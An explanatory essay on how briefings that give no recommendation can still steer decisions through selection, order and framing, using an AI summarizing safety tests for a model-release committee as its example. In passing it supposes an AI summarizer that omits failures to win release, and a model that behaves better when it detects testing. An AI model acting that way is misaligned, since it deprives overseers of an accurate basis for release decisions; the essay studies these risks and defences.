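# How briefings that give no recommendation can still steer decisions

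## What an evidence-only briefing is and why people ask for one

An evidence-only briefing summarizes findings for someone who has a decision to make, without explicitly recommending an option. Medical researchers write such briefings for doctors and health ministries, and climate scientists write them for governments. The summarizer can also be an AI system, which might, for example, condense the safety evidence about a new AI model for the people who must approve its training or release.

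Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. Its testers ran 40 safety tests, and the model passed 34 and failed 6. The release committee wants a one-page summary, which has room for eight results, and an AI system writes it. The full record is all the findings the summarizer had to work from, which here means all 40 results.

The summarizer has to choose which eight results go on the page. This choice is called selection, and the procedure behind it is the selection rule. The rule might be "take the eight tests that concern the most serious harms" or "take the eight most recent", and the summarizer may or may not state it. The summarizer also has to choose the order of the results and how to word each one. Several true wordings are usually available. For example, "the model passed 34 of 40 tests", "the model failed six tests" and "the model failed 15 percent of its tests" all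 describe the same record. Framing is the choice among such wordings, comparisons and units.

Choosing which results to include gives the summarizer a great deal of discretion. There are about 77 million ways to choose eight results from 40, and every one of the resulting pages could be accurate line by line. The most flattering pages contain eight passes, and the least flattering contain all six failures and two passes. A page in proportion to the record would contain roughly seven passes and one failure, but the summarizer would still have to choose which failure. That choice matters if the model gave a rude answer in one failed test and working instructions for a cyberattack in another.

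### Steering and informing

A briefing is supposed to change minds, so influence alone is not a problem. If a committee meant to release the model and then learns that it failed six tests, the committee has good reason to think again, and nobody has manipulated it. Steering means moving a reader to a different decision from the one the same reader would make after absorbing the full record. If D(x) is the decision a given reader makes after taking in x, B is the briefing and R is the full record, then steering occurs when D(B) differs from D(R).

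Suppose a committee would refuse release if it knew about the cyberattack instructions. It will refuse if its page includes that failure, as it would with the full record, but approve if the page lists eight passes and leaves the failure out. The omission steers the committee, even though the page contains no false statement.

Under this definition, whether a page steers a decision depends on who reads it. Another committee might release the model even after studying all 40 results, perhaps because it trusts the filters that the company has placed around the model. The page of eight passes would leave that committee worse informed and more confident than it should be, but would not steer it, because the committee would make the same decision with the full results. Whether a page steered a decision also doesn't show whether the decision was good. If the 40 tests were badly designed, a page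 that reported them faithfully could lead the committee to a disastrous release without steering it.

Here, "absorbing" the reports means reading them with enough time and attention to take everything in. Handing the committee 40 test reports an hour before the meeting would not produce D(R), because the members would skim them and might well decide worse than they would have with a good page. Few readers have the time and attention to absorb everything, which is why people need briefings, so the members of a real committee can seldom tell whether a page has steered them.

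A briefing can also steer a decision without anyone intending it. A summarizer that picked its eight results at random would miss all six failures about 24 percent of the time, and each time the first committee would approve what it would otherwise have refused.

Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, holds its authors to a similar standard. (A systematic review gathers and assesses the studies on one question by a stated method.) Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting the review*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, tell authors to check that readers of a short version will come away with "the same overall understanding" of the conclusions as readers of the full text, partly because some readers will only have the abstract. Since this standard concerns what readers understand rather than what they decide, a summary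 can meet it and still steer decisions. Two people may share an overall understanding of a drug's effects and still decide differently because one of them never read about a rare side effect that mattered to her.

### Why advisers withhold recommendations

People who ask for only the evidence usually want the decision to stay with the person accountable for it. An executive who approves a release because an adviser recommended it can later say that she followed advice. If the adviser is an AI system, it cannot take on that responsibility, because nobody can fire a language model or call it before a court.

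They may also worry about anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgment close to a figure or opinion one has already seen. A committee that reads "release" at the top of the page may treat the eight results as support for that verdict instead of weighing them independently. When an AI writes the summary, anchoring can become over-reliance, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. Some designers of decision tools have likewise proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option but no recommendation.

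The third motive is to keep values out of the adviser's job, and Cochrane has explained it most fully. In the 2011 edition of Cochrane's handbook, since superseded, Holger Schünemann and colleagues wrote that anyone who recommends a treatment must weigh its benefits against its harms and costs. This takes information and judgment beyond what a systematic review supplies, and it is normally left to the people who write clinical guidelines. The handbook therefore states that Cochrane review authors "should not make recommendations."

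Authors who felt compelled to discuss what patients might do could instead describe which actions fit which preferences. The handbook's example is a review of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for prolonging the lives of people with cancer. Patients who highly value living even slightly longer and do not much mind the risk of bleeding or the burden of treatment may choose the drug, while patients who dread bleeding may not. The trial results are the same for both groups, and a reviewer could not determine which group is right by analysing them further.

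The current handbook keeps the rule but gives a somewhat different reason. Cumpston and colleagues write that recommendations for practice "should not be given in Cochrane reviews" because readers work in different settings and circumstances, and advice that suits one may be wrong for another. Yet they also want each review to include a section on implications for practice, which should be "as practical and unambiguous as possible". A Cochrane author therefore has to interpret the evidence for people who will act on it without telling them how to act, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

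The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, makes much the same distinction. Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and has since amended, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal objectively with factors that bear on applying particular policies. The IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. According to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, its assessments may present projections under different scenarios and discuss the implications of various responses, but "they do not tell policymakers what actions to take". Mahecic (2025), the panel's head of communications, listed this rule among the key principles for the current assessment cycle.

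Responsibility probably matters more for the IPCC than for Cochrane. Governments use the IPCC's assessments as common ground in the United Nations climate negotiations, and a report with recommendations would look like another negotiating position. But there is a tension in this arrangement. *Policy relevance and neutrality*, a study of the panel from Cambridge University Press, points out that the IPCC is governmental as well as scientific, and is concerned with governing the world as well as understanding it.

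Not every organization that sets methods for systematic reviews tells authors to withhold recommendations. JBI, an Australian organization, tells its authors to include recommendations for practice, which must rest on "the documented results, not reviewer opinion". This helps a nurse who consults a review to find out what to do. But the instruction is hard to follow in the heparin case, because the results there don't yield a recommendation until someone judges how bad bleeding is compared with an earlier death. A reviewer who makes that judgment is adding an opinion.

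Companies that build AI models can also ask for a safety case, which is quite unlike an evidence-only briefing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer states an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer then argues that the system meets it, supplies the evidence, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. A reviewer checks the document before it goes to decision-makers, and the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

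Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information". The committee's page of eight results could fairly be called just a collection. A reader of a safety case knows which conclusion the developer wants her to accept and can look for the weak step. The same is true, to a lesser degree, when an AI system gives an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a judgment of how likely a model is to be safe. The page of eight results has no stated conclusion for her to test.

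### The argument in three premises

The case for thinking that an evidence-only briefing can still shape the decision is short.

1. A summarizer must select findings, put them in some order and word them.
2. Each of these choices can change what the reader decides.
3. Leaving out the recommendation leaves all three choices in place.

It follows that a summarizer who recommends nothing can still steer.

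The summarizer has to make choices, almost as a matter of logic. If a page has room for only eight of 40 results, someone must select the eight, put them in order, and decide how to express each one. A longer page would help only with selection, because a committee that received all 40 results would still read them in a particular order and in somebody's words.

It is nearly as certain that removing the recommendation leaves the summarizer's other choices in place, since deleting "we recommend release" from the foot of a page changes nothing above it. A summarizer that knows from the start that it may not recommend might write a different page, but it still has to make those choices. It might choose more evenly because it has no verdict to defend, or less evenly if it has a view and no open way to express it.

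The remaining claim, that these choices can change decisions, needs to be tested by experiment. The argument would be sound even if most committees would reach the same verdict from any reasonable page of eight results, but it would then have little practical interest. Its importance depends on how often selection, order and framing change real decisions, and by how much.

The bodies that forbid recommendations evidently take the possibility seriously, since they regulate all of these choices. Under the rules that Cumpston and colleagues set out, a Cochrane review's summary table typically covers seven outcomes or fewer, about as many as fit on the committee's page. Authors must say which outcomes they prioritized, and they must keep the main ones in the table even when no study has reported on them. The table must come before the background section. The older Cochrane handbook warned that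 authors commonly call a statistically inconclusive trend "promising" when it favors the treatment, but do not call an equally large trend in the other direction a "warning sign". It advised them to imagine the results reversed and ask how they would have described them.

According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the Summary for Policymakers needs "approval", the panel's strictest form of endorsement, in which governments agree the text line by line. Other material can pass by "acceptance", without that scrutiny. Governments spend days negotiating the sentences of a document that recommends nothing, presumably because they think the wording makes a difference. They could be wrong about the size of the effect.

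One reason to withhold a recommendation is to leave responsibility with the committee, and formally that works. Another is to keep the summarizer's values out, which is harder. A summarizer that gives one of the briefing's eight places to the cyberattack failure and none to the rude answer has already judged which harm matters more. Most people would agree with that judgment, but they would agree less readily on whether a small chance of a cyberattack deserves a place ahead of a large chance of bad medical advice.

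If the three premises are true, a summarizer who gives only the evidence still influences the decision, though the person who asked for it may suppose otherwise. Leaving out the recommendation may reduce that influence, since a recommendation could sway readers beyond the findings printed beside it, or it may mainly hide the influence. A committee that reads "we recommend release" knows that the summarizer has a view and can ask what the page leaves out, but eight passes with no comment don't prompt that question. The influence could also become both smaller and harder to see, and the committee would then have to weigh the wrong decisions it avoids against those it no longer has a reason to question.

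## Selection: which findings the reader sees

Selection is the easiest of the summarizer's three choices to quantify. In the earlier example, the model passed 34 of the company's 40 tests. We can assume that every model is either safe, with a 0.95 probability of passing any given test, or unsafe, with a probability of 0.80. We can also assume that the tests are independent and that the committee initially considers the two kinds equally likely. Real tests overlap, and nobody knows their pass rates this precisely, but these assumptions let us calculate what the committee should believe after reading a given page.

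### What eight passes mean

Bayes's rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of "safe" afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if safe ÷ chance of the evidence if unsafe)

The odds that the model is safe start at 1. Each pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each failure by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so a single failure slightly outweighs eight passes. After 34 passes and six failures, the odds are about 0.084. A committee that has taken all 40 results into account should therefore think the model is about 8 percent likely to be safe.

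If the committee members see only the page of eight passes and take these for a random sample of the 40 results, their odds that the model is safe rise to about 3.95 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A committee that approves any model it considers at least 75 percent likely to be safe would then release this one, though it would have refused on the full record.

A committee that knows the summarizer picked only passes should instead keep its probability that the model is safe at 50 percent. Safe and unsafe models both pass at least eight of the 40 tests almost every time, so the summarizer could have filled the page with passes for either kind. The eight passes are therefore no evidence of which kind this model is.

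If the summarizer instead lists failures first and adds passes only after listing every failure, a page of eight passes means that the model had no failures, and the probability that it is safe rises to 99.9 percent. The "chance of the evidence" in the formula is the chance that the committee would see this page, which depends on the selection rule as well as on the model.

The table shows the probability a reader should assign to the model being safe if they know both the rule and the total number of tests.

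| The page | Results picked at random | Passes first | Failures first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight passes | 80% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Six failures, two passes | 0.03% | practically 0 | 8% |

Cautious selection can mislead too. A reader who mistakes the page of six failures for a random sample will put the chance that the model is safe at 0.03 percent, more than 200 times too low. A committee that requires 75 percent would refuse this model either way, so the page would not change its decision. But if a better model passed 38 of its 40 tests, the full record would put its chance of being safe at 98 percent. A reader who saw only its two failures and six of its passes, and took them for a random sample, would put that chance at 15 percent. A summarizer that puts failures first out of caution, without telling the committee, can stop a release that the full record would support.

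The easiest fix is to print the totals. In this simple calculation, the single line "34 of 40 passed" contains all the information in the full record about whether the model is safe. A page that shows passes and failures in roughly the right proportion but omits the totals is much less informative. Seven passes and one failure, read as a random sample, give 45 percent, because eight results are much weaker evidence than 40. The totals are enough only because the calculation treats all tests as equal. When some failures matter more than others, the committee needs to know which tests the model failed, and someone has to select findings again.

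### Readers who assume the worst

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that readers can protect themselves from selective reporting. Grossman's paper was about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom's was about good and bad news.

Suppose the summarizer wants the model released. It may omit the number of failed tests but may not lie about it, and the committee knows all this. A summarizer with no failures to report will say so, which means that silence implies at least one. A summarizer with exactly one failure then does better to disclose it than to let the committee suspect more. Silence now implies two or more, so a summarizer with two has the same reason to disclose them. The same reasoning applies to each higher number, until only a summarizer whose model failed every test has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists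 call this unraveling. If the committee assumes the worst about every omission, it learns the number of failures, and the summarizer gains nothing by hiding it.

The argument requires the committee to know which way the summarizer leans, because "the worst" means hidden failures if the summarizer favors release and hidden passes if it favors refusal. Few committees could tell which way an AI summarizer leans. The argument also requires enough space to report every result. A page with room for eight of 40 results leaves out 32 even if its writer is honest, and a committee that assumed all 32 were failures would refuse every model it considered.

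In 1985, Ronald Dye identified another weakness by considering a manager who may or may not have received information about a company's value. Investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so a manager with bad news loses little by keeping quiet.

The same thing can happen to the release committee. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the testers tried to get cyberattack instructions out of the model, and a 20 percent chance that the model would supply them. The summarizer reports the result only if the model passed. If the committee knew that the testers had run this test, it could conclude from a missing result that the model failed. Since it doesn't know, it should raise its estimate of the risk only from 20 percent to 33 percent, because a missing result usually means that nobody ran the test. A list of the tests that were run, even without results,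 would let the committee infer the failure.

### Readers who overlook the gap

Even where the conditions for unraveling hold, readers have to work out what an omission implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do, using a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

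Senders reported favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones that the theory predicts they would disclose. They had good reason to withhold them, because many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. For example, if senders holding a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the withheld number is 1.5 on average, but a receiver who reads nothing into the silence and picks the middle of the range will guess 3.

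Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. A release committee is in a similar position because it may never learn what a page left out.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) made sure that participants knew the selection rule. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin. They could therefore work out that a hidden number was 70 on average if they had guessed high, and 130 if they had guessed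 low.

In one round the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two more were hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives the right estimate, 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s and gave a median answer of 110. The 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers gave a median answer of 120. Enke scored all eight rounds on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely. The group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, and its mistakes cut expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

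Many of the participants behind these averages either corrected for the hidden numbers or ignored them altogether, and fewer fell in between. Two committee members could therefore read the same page, know the same rule and form quite different beliefs.

Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that participants often did not think about the hidden numbers. They neglected them even when the computer chose at random what to hide, so there was no bias to correct. They neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, although the hidden ones were no harder to infer. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference, but an on-screen reminder of the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. So a line such as "this page leaves out 32 of 40 results" is probably worth printing, though it won't work on everyone.

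These were laboratory tasks for modest payments, and a professional committee might do better. But it would also have far more to read, and in Enke's experiments complexity made the neglect worse. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where participants could learn from the outcomes of other people's decisions. The bias was more severe when those other people were more sophisticated, presumably because good investors avoid bad projects, so participants see fewer bad outcomes.

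### The Challenger launch

Missing results played a part in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait until the temperature reached at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, as it had on the coldest previous launch. The rockets' joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas, and the gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. Freezing weather was on the way, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

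The discussion that night concentrated on the seven flights with O-ring damage, which had joint temperatures between 53 and 75 degrees. The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that these seven flights, taken alone, show nothing unusual about the cold. But NASA had also recovered the boosters from 16 flights without such damage, all launched at 66 degrees or warmer. So the O-rings were damaged on all four flights below 65 degrees, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 250.

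Showing only the damaged flights weakened the argument for caution, even though it looks like the cautious choice, much like putting failures first. The danger was visible only when cold flights were compared with warm ones. In the 40-test example, a reader can work out the number of missing passes from the total, and one pass is like another. But each undamaged flight had its own temperature, which a reader could not work out from knowing only that there were 16 of them.

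The engineers reached the right recommendation from the incomplete evidence, but their managers overruled them under pressure from an important customer, so the missing data points alone do not explain the accident. Nobody can know whether the full table would have changed the outcome. Another omission may have mattered more. According to the commission, the senior NASA officials who made the final decision received Thiokol's approval without knowing that the contractor had at first advised against the launch, or that its engineers still objected.

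### A reader who knows the rule

Making the summarizer disclose its selection rule would not always stop a selective briefing from steering readers. Enke's results suggest that many readers would fail to use the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can steer even a reader who knows the rule and reasons perfectly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

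Without an investigation, the judge would always acquit, because only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead her to convict only those 30 percent. The prosecutor's best design gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get that result, so the judge who sees it thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in that case, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. If the design incriminated slightly fewer innocent defendants, an incriminating result would make guilt more likely than innocence and give her a positive reason to convict.

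This prosecutor reports everything the investigation found, so the briefing matches the full record and, by the definition used here, no one steers the judge. But the mathematics is the same for a summarizer that already knows who is guilty and commits to a public rule for issuing one of two pages. It would issue the incriminating page for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. The judge would have acquitted those 30 innocent defendants if she had seen the full record, so the rule steers her in 30 cases out of 100.

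Knowing the rule gives the judge some protection, because a rational reader who knows it can't end up worse off on average than she would be with no briefing. But the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without reading anything, so all the benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor.

There is also a limit to how often a sender can get such a reader to act, because her beliefs, averaged over all the pages she might receive, must equal the belief she started with. If she starts at probability p and acts only at probability t or above, where t is higher than p, the limit is a fraction p/t of cases. For the judge, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. A release committee that starts at 50 percent and requires 75 would approve at most 67 percent of models, when only 50 percent are safe. If it requires 99 percent, it would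 approve at most 50.5 percent. A committee with a high bar is therefore at less risk from a selection rule it knows and understands.

Unraveling doesn't protect the judge. Kamenica (2019), in a review of later work, describes a version in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, learns it in private and then reveals only what suits him, in verifiable statements. The outcomes are the same as under a binding rule. A developer that chooses its own safety tests is in much the same position as the prosecutor. It could pick tests that every safe model and many unsafe ones pass, and then publish every result.

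Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender can do as well with messages that recommend an action as with any other kind. For this judge, "the fingerprints match" and "convict" carry the same information if the prosecutor would send them in the same cases, so banning recommendations would not reduce this prosecutor's influence.

Disclosing the rule used to select findings can stop a page of eight passes from looking like a random sample, but whoever chose the rule still controls which findings the reader sees. Disclosure also depends on the summarizer being able to describe its rule accurately. A person can decide to report the most serious failures and then do so. An AI system can state the same rule, but its choices come from its training and its prompt, and the stated rule may describe them badly.

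### What AI summarizers leave out

AI systems often leave out important information even when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) evaluated AI summaries of 120 video clips and found that 35.8 percent missed something legally relevant that was visible on screen.

Medicine has more evidence, because many doctors now use AI "scribes", which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of errors. In the paper's own census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, 31 percent had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures involved allergies and medication that the notes left out or recorded wrongly.

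Clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note differed materially from its transcript. In the larger collection, missing facts accounted for 56 percent of the discrepancies. Some omissions are harmless, since a good note is shorter than the conversation. A fair comparison sets an AI summary against what a busy person would have written.

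A summary can also keep a finding and drop the words that limit it. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Summaries by three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, stated broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate roughly doubled the rate of such generalizations. In a safety briefing, the same kind of omission would turn "the model refused all 200 harmful requests in English" into "the model refuses harmful requests", and a committee would have no reason to ask about other languages.

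Journalists can lose a study's details in the same way. In *AI Chatbots Are Becoming Even Worse At Summarizing Data*, Wilkins described the 73 percent figure first as a rate of omitted details and then as a rate of inaccurate answers. The figure was actually the top of the range for overbroad conclusions.

Those three models are now well out of date, but newer ones behave similarly. *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online article, describes Ross's March 2026 test of ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their summaries of a historical text left out most of the story, including the only woman who took an active part in it.

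Summaries can change their sources consistently in one direction. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of news articles by three browsers with built-in AI. The articles supported about 83 percent of the summaries' sentences, but the summaries toned down partisan and emotional content, anger more often than fear. Many newspaper readers would welcome that, but a release committee might not, because a tester's alarm at what a model did can be a finding in itself.

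A summarizer that regularly omits bad news or limiting conditions is more worrying than one that picks results at random, because it will push every committee that uses it in the same direction. A random selection will still include some of the failures most of the time.

### Rules fixed in advance and lists of omissions

If disclosing the rule is not enough, the committee can require a good rule and set it before anyone sees the results. For the 40 tests, it might require the totals first, then every failure involving the most serious harms, then other failures as space allows. Cochrane's rule that the main outcomes stay in the summary table works partly this way, because an outcome that no study reported leaves a visible empty row.

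Fixing the rule early prevents the summarizer from choosing the results it likes, but someone can still choose a rule that will probably produce those results. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also commits in advance. A developer that suspects its model is weak at refusing cyberattack requests could propose a rule that gives most of the page to medical advice. The committee should therefore choose the rule itself, or at least leave the choice to someone who has no preference about whether the model is released. Even then, deciding which harms count as most serious is partly a value judgment.

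A written rule at least makes such judgments more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two leading AI models grade the importance of clinical details without guidance, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66, but the comparison is rough because the pairs of models and the sets of details also differed.

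A fixed rule can also omit important findings that nobody expected. Suppose the testers happen to notice that the model behaves better whenever it can tell that it is being tested. That could undermine all 34 passes, but a rule that covers only test results would leave it out. The committee could reserve a place on the page for anything important that the rule missed. The summarizer would regain some discretion, but the committee would know where on the page it was used.

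People also break their own rules. Medical researchers register in advance which outcomes their trials will report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against those plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as specified. The team could catch the others because the plans were public, so a committee that sets a rule should also have someone check the finished briefing against it.

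The other counter-measure is a list of what the page leaves out. For the company's tests, this could be an appendix with one line for each of the 32 missing results. The committee would then know which tests existed, which would remove the uncertainty Dye described. The list would also provide the kind of reminder that halved neglect in Enke's experiment. This is easy with 40 results, but a large testing program can produce thousands of transcripts. No committee will read a list that long, so someone or something has to decide which omissions to mention.

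Researchers have begun to automate the search for omissions in summaries of medical records. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a system that scores every sentence in a patient's hospital notes for importance and keeps the 100 highest-scoring ones. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of them, and the system lists any that are missing as possible omissions. This list could help a doctor a good deal, but it is also a selection, and it won't include an omitted sentence that the scoring model ranked too low.

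*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary omits a particular fact from its source, such as a dose. The method replaces the dose in the source with other doses, keeps the summary unchanged and measures how much the probability that a language model assigns to the summary changes. The probability should change more if the summary covers the dose than if it leaves the dose out. Someone has to name the fact before the method can test for its omission.

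Fox and colleagues found that a simpler check, asking a second AI system whether anything is missing, hardly works. They made flawed copies of accurate clinical notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering something in others, and had AI judges score each copy and its original. Eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact had been removed, where 50 percent is chance. Physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to AI judges. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question about missing content gives the judge nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point to.

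The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. The other flagged 25 percent and 3 percent. Both methods missed most of the incomplete notes, and both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Safety reports differ from clinical notes, and AI judges may improve, but a committee that relies on such a check should not take the absence of a flag as proof that the page is complete.

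Even a perfect list of a briefing's omissions could include only findings from the full record. If nobody tested whether the model gives out cyberattack instructions, there would be no result to list. If an AI system also chose which hazards to test, the engineers may never have thought of that one.

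## Order: which findings come first

After choosing eight results for the committee's page, the summarizer has to decide which one comes first. The order makes no difference to a reader who follows Bayes's rule, because the rule multiplies the odds by one factor per result, and the product is the same in any order. Such a reader gets 45 percent from seven passes and one failure, wherever the failure appears on the page.

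The order of findings can change a reader's conclusion if she lets earlier evidence fade even slightly. Suppose the logarithm of her odds shrinks by 10 percent before she takes in each new result. She will put the chance that the model is safe at 56 percent if the failure comes first, but at 36 percent if it comes last. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* makes the general point that people who give too little weight to what they already believed will be swayed most by the latest evidence, while people who only misjudge the strength of new evidence will end up with the same belief in any order.

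A primacy effect occurs when earlier information influences a judgment more than later information, and a recency effect is the reverse. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* gives a well-known example of primacy, in which people judge someone more favorably if they hear about the person's good traits before the bad ones. Order affects experts too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a study in which physicians saw both laboratory results and a physical examination, and their diagnoses depended on which they saw first.

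### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, a formula for predicting which effect will occur. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, set it out in a form that amounts to this:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the finding − reference point)

Beliefs run from 0 to 1, and the strength of a finding runs from −1 to 1. When a reader evaluates a claim such as "this model is safe", the reference point is 0. The weight of a finding equals her current belief if the finding is worrying, and 1 minus her current belief if it is reassuring. A reader who is confident in the claim therefore lowers her belief more than a doubtful reader does after a worrying finding, and raises it less after a reassuring one.

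Suppose a committee member starts at 0.5 and reads one reassuring result with a strength of 0.5 and one worrying result with a strength of −0.5.

| | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring result first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Worrying result first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

The same two results leave her at 37.5 percent or 62.5 percent, depending on their order, and the one she reads last has more influence. With these weights, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points), whatever she believed at the start. If both results are reassuring, their order doesn't matter, because each removes a fixed fraction of her remaining doubt.

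If the member's attention drops enough between the two results, the first has more influence on her, an effect called primacy. The full version of the formula also multiplies each weight by the reader's sensitivity to new evidence, which Hogarth and Einhorn expected to fall over a long series. If the member gives the second result only half its normal weight, she ends at 56 percent when the reassuring result comes first and at 44 percent when the worrying one does. The order makes no difference if the second result gets two-thirds of its normal weight.

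Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguished people who revise their belief after every item from people who read everything and judge once. For a short series of mixed findings, they predicted that later findings would have more influence (recency) on people who revise as they go. They predicted that earlier findings would have more influence (primacy) on people who judge once, if the findings are simple, because these readers anchor on the first finding and make a single adjustment for all the rest. If the findings are complex, these readers also have to work through them one at a time, so Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency for them too. In a series of roughly 17 items or more, they expected early findings to dominate for both groups.

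### How well the predictions hold up

The prediction that later findings have more influence, known as recency, has the best support. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) had 40 students identify approaching planes as friendly or hostile in a naval simulator. The students learned whether each plane was on a commercial air route and whether it identified itself by radio as commercial. Over 50 rounds with feedback, half always got the route first and half always got the radio reply first. A plane that was off the route but replied was equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Students called such planes friendly more often if the reassuring reply came last. For planes that were on the route but didn't reply, the difference was not statistically significant. When the students later rated an off-route plane that replied, they again judged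 it friendlier if the reply came last.

Practice with feedback did not eliminate the recency effect in these students, and training may not do so either. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency even among people trained to understand the task. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value, as the formula implies. Schreiner and colleagues (2024), in *Time for an Update*, used a task closer to reading a briefing. They showed participants a series of invented study results on the same hypothesis, and participants gave the most recent study more weight than the earlier ones.

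The predictions have been less accurate for people who judge once, at the end. In experiments on investment decisions, these participants have sometimes shown recency and sometimes no order effect. However, *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* argues that primacy is better documented in decision-making, and better explained. The evidence is too mixed to predict confidently whether the findings at the top or bottom of a page will sway a committee more.

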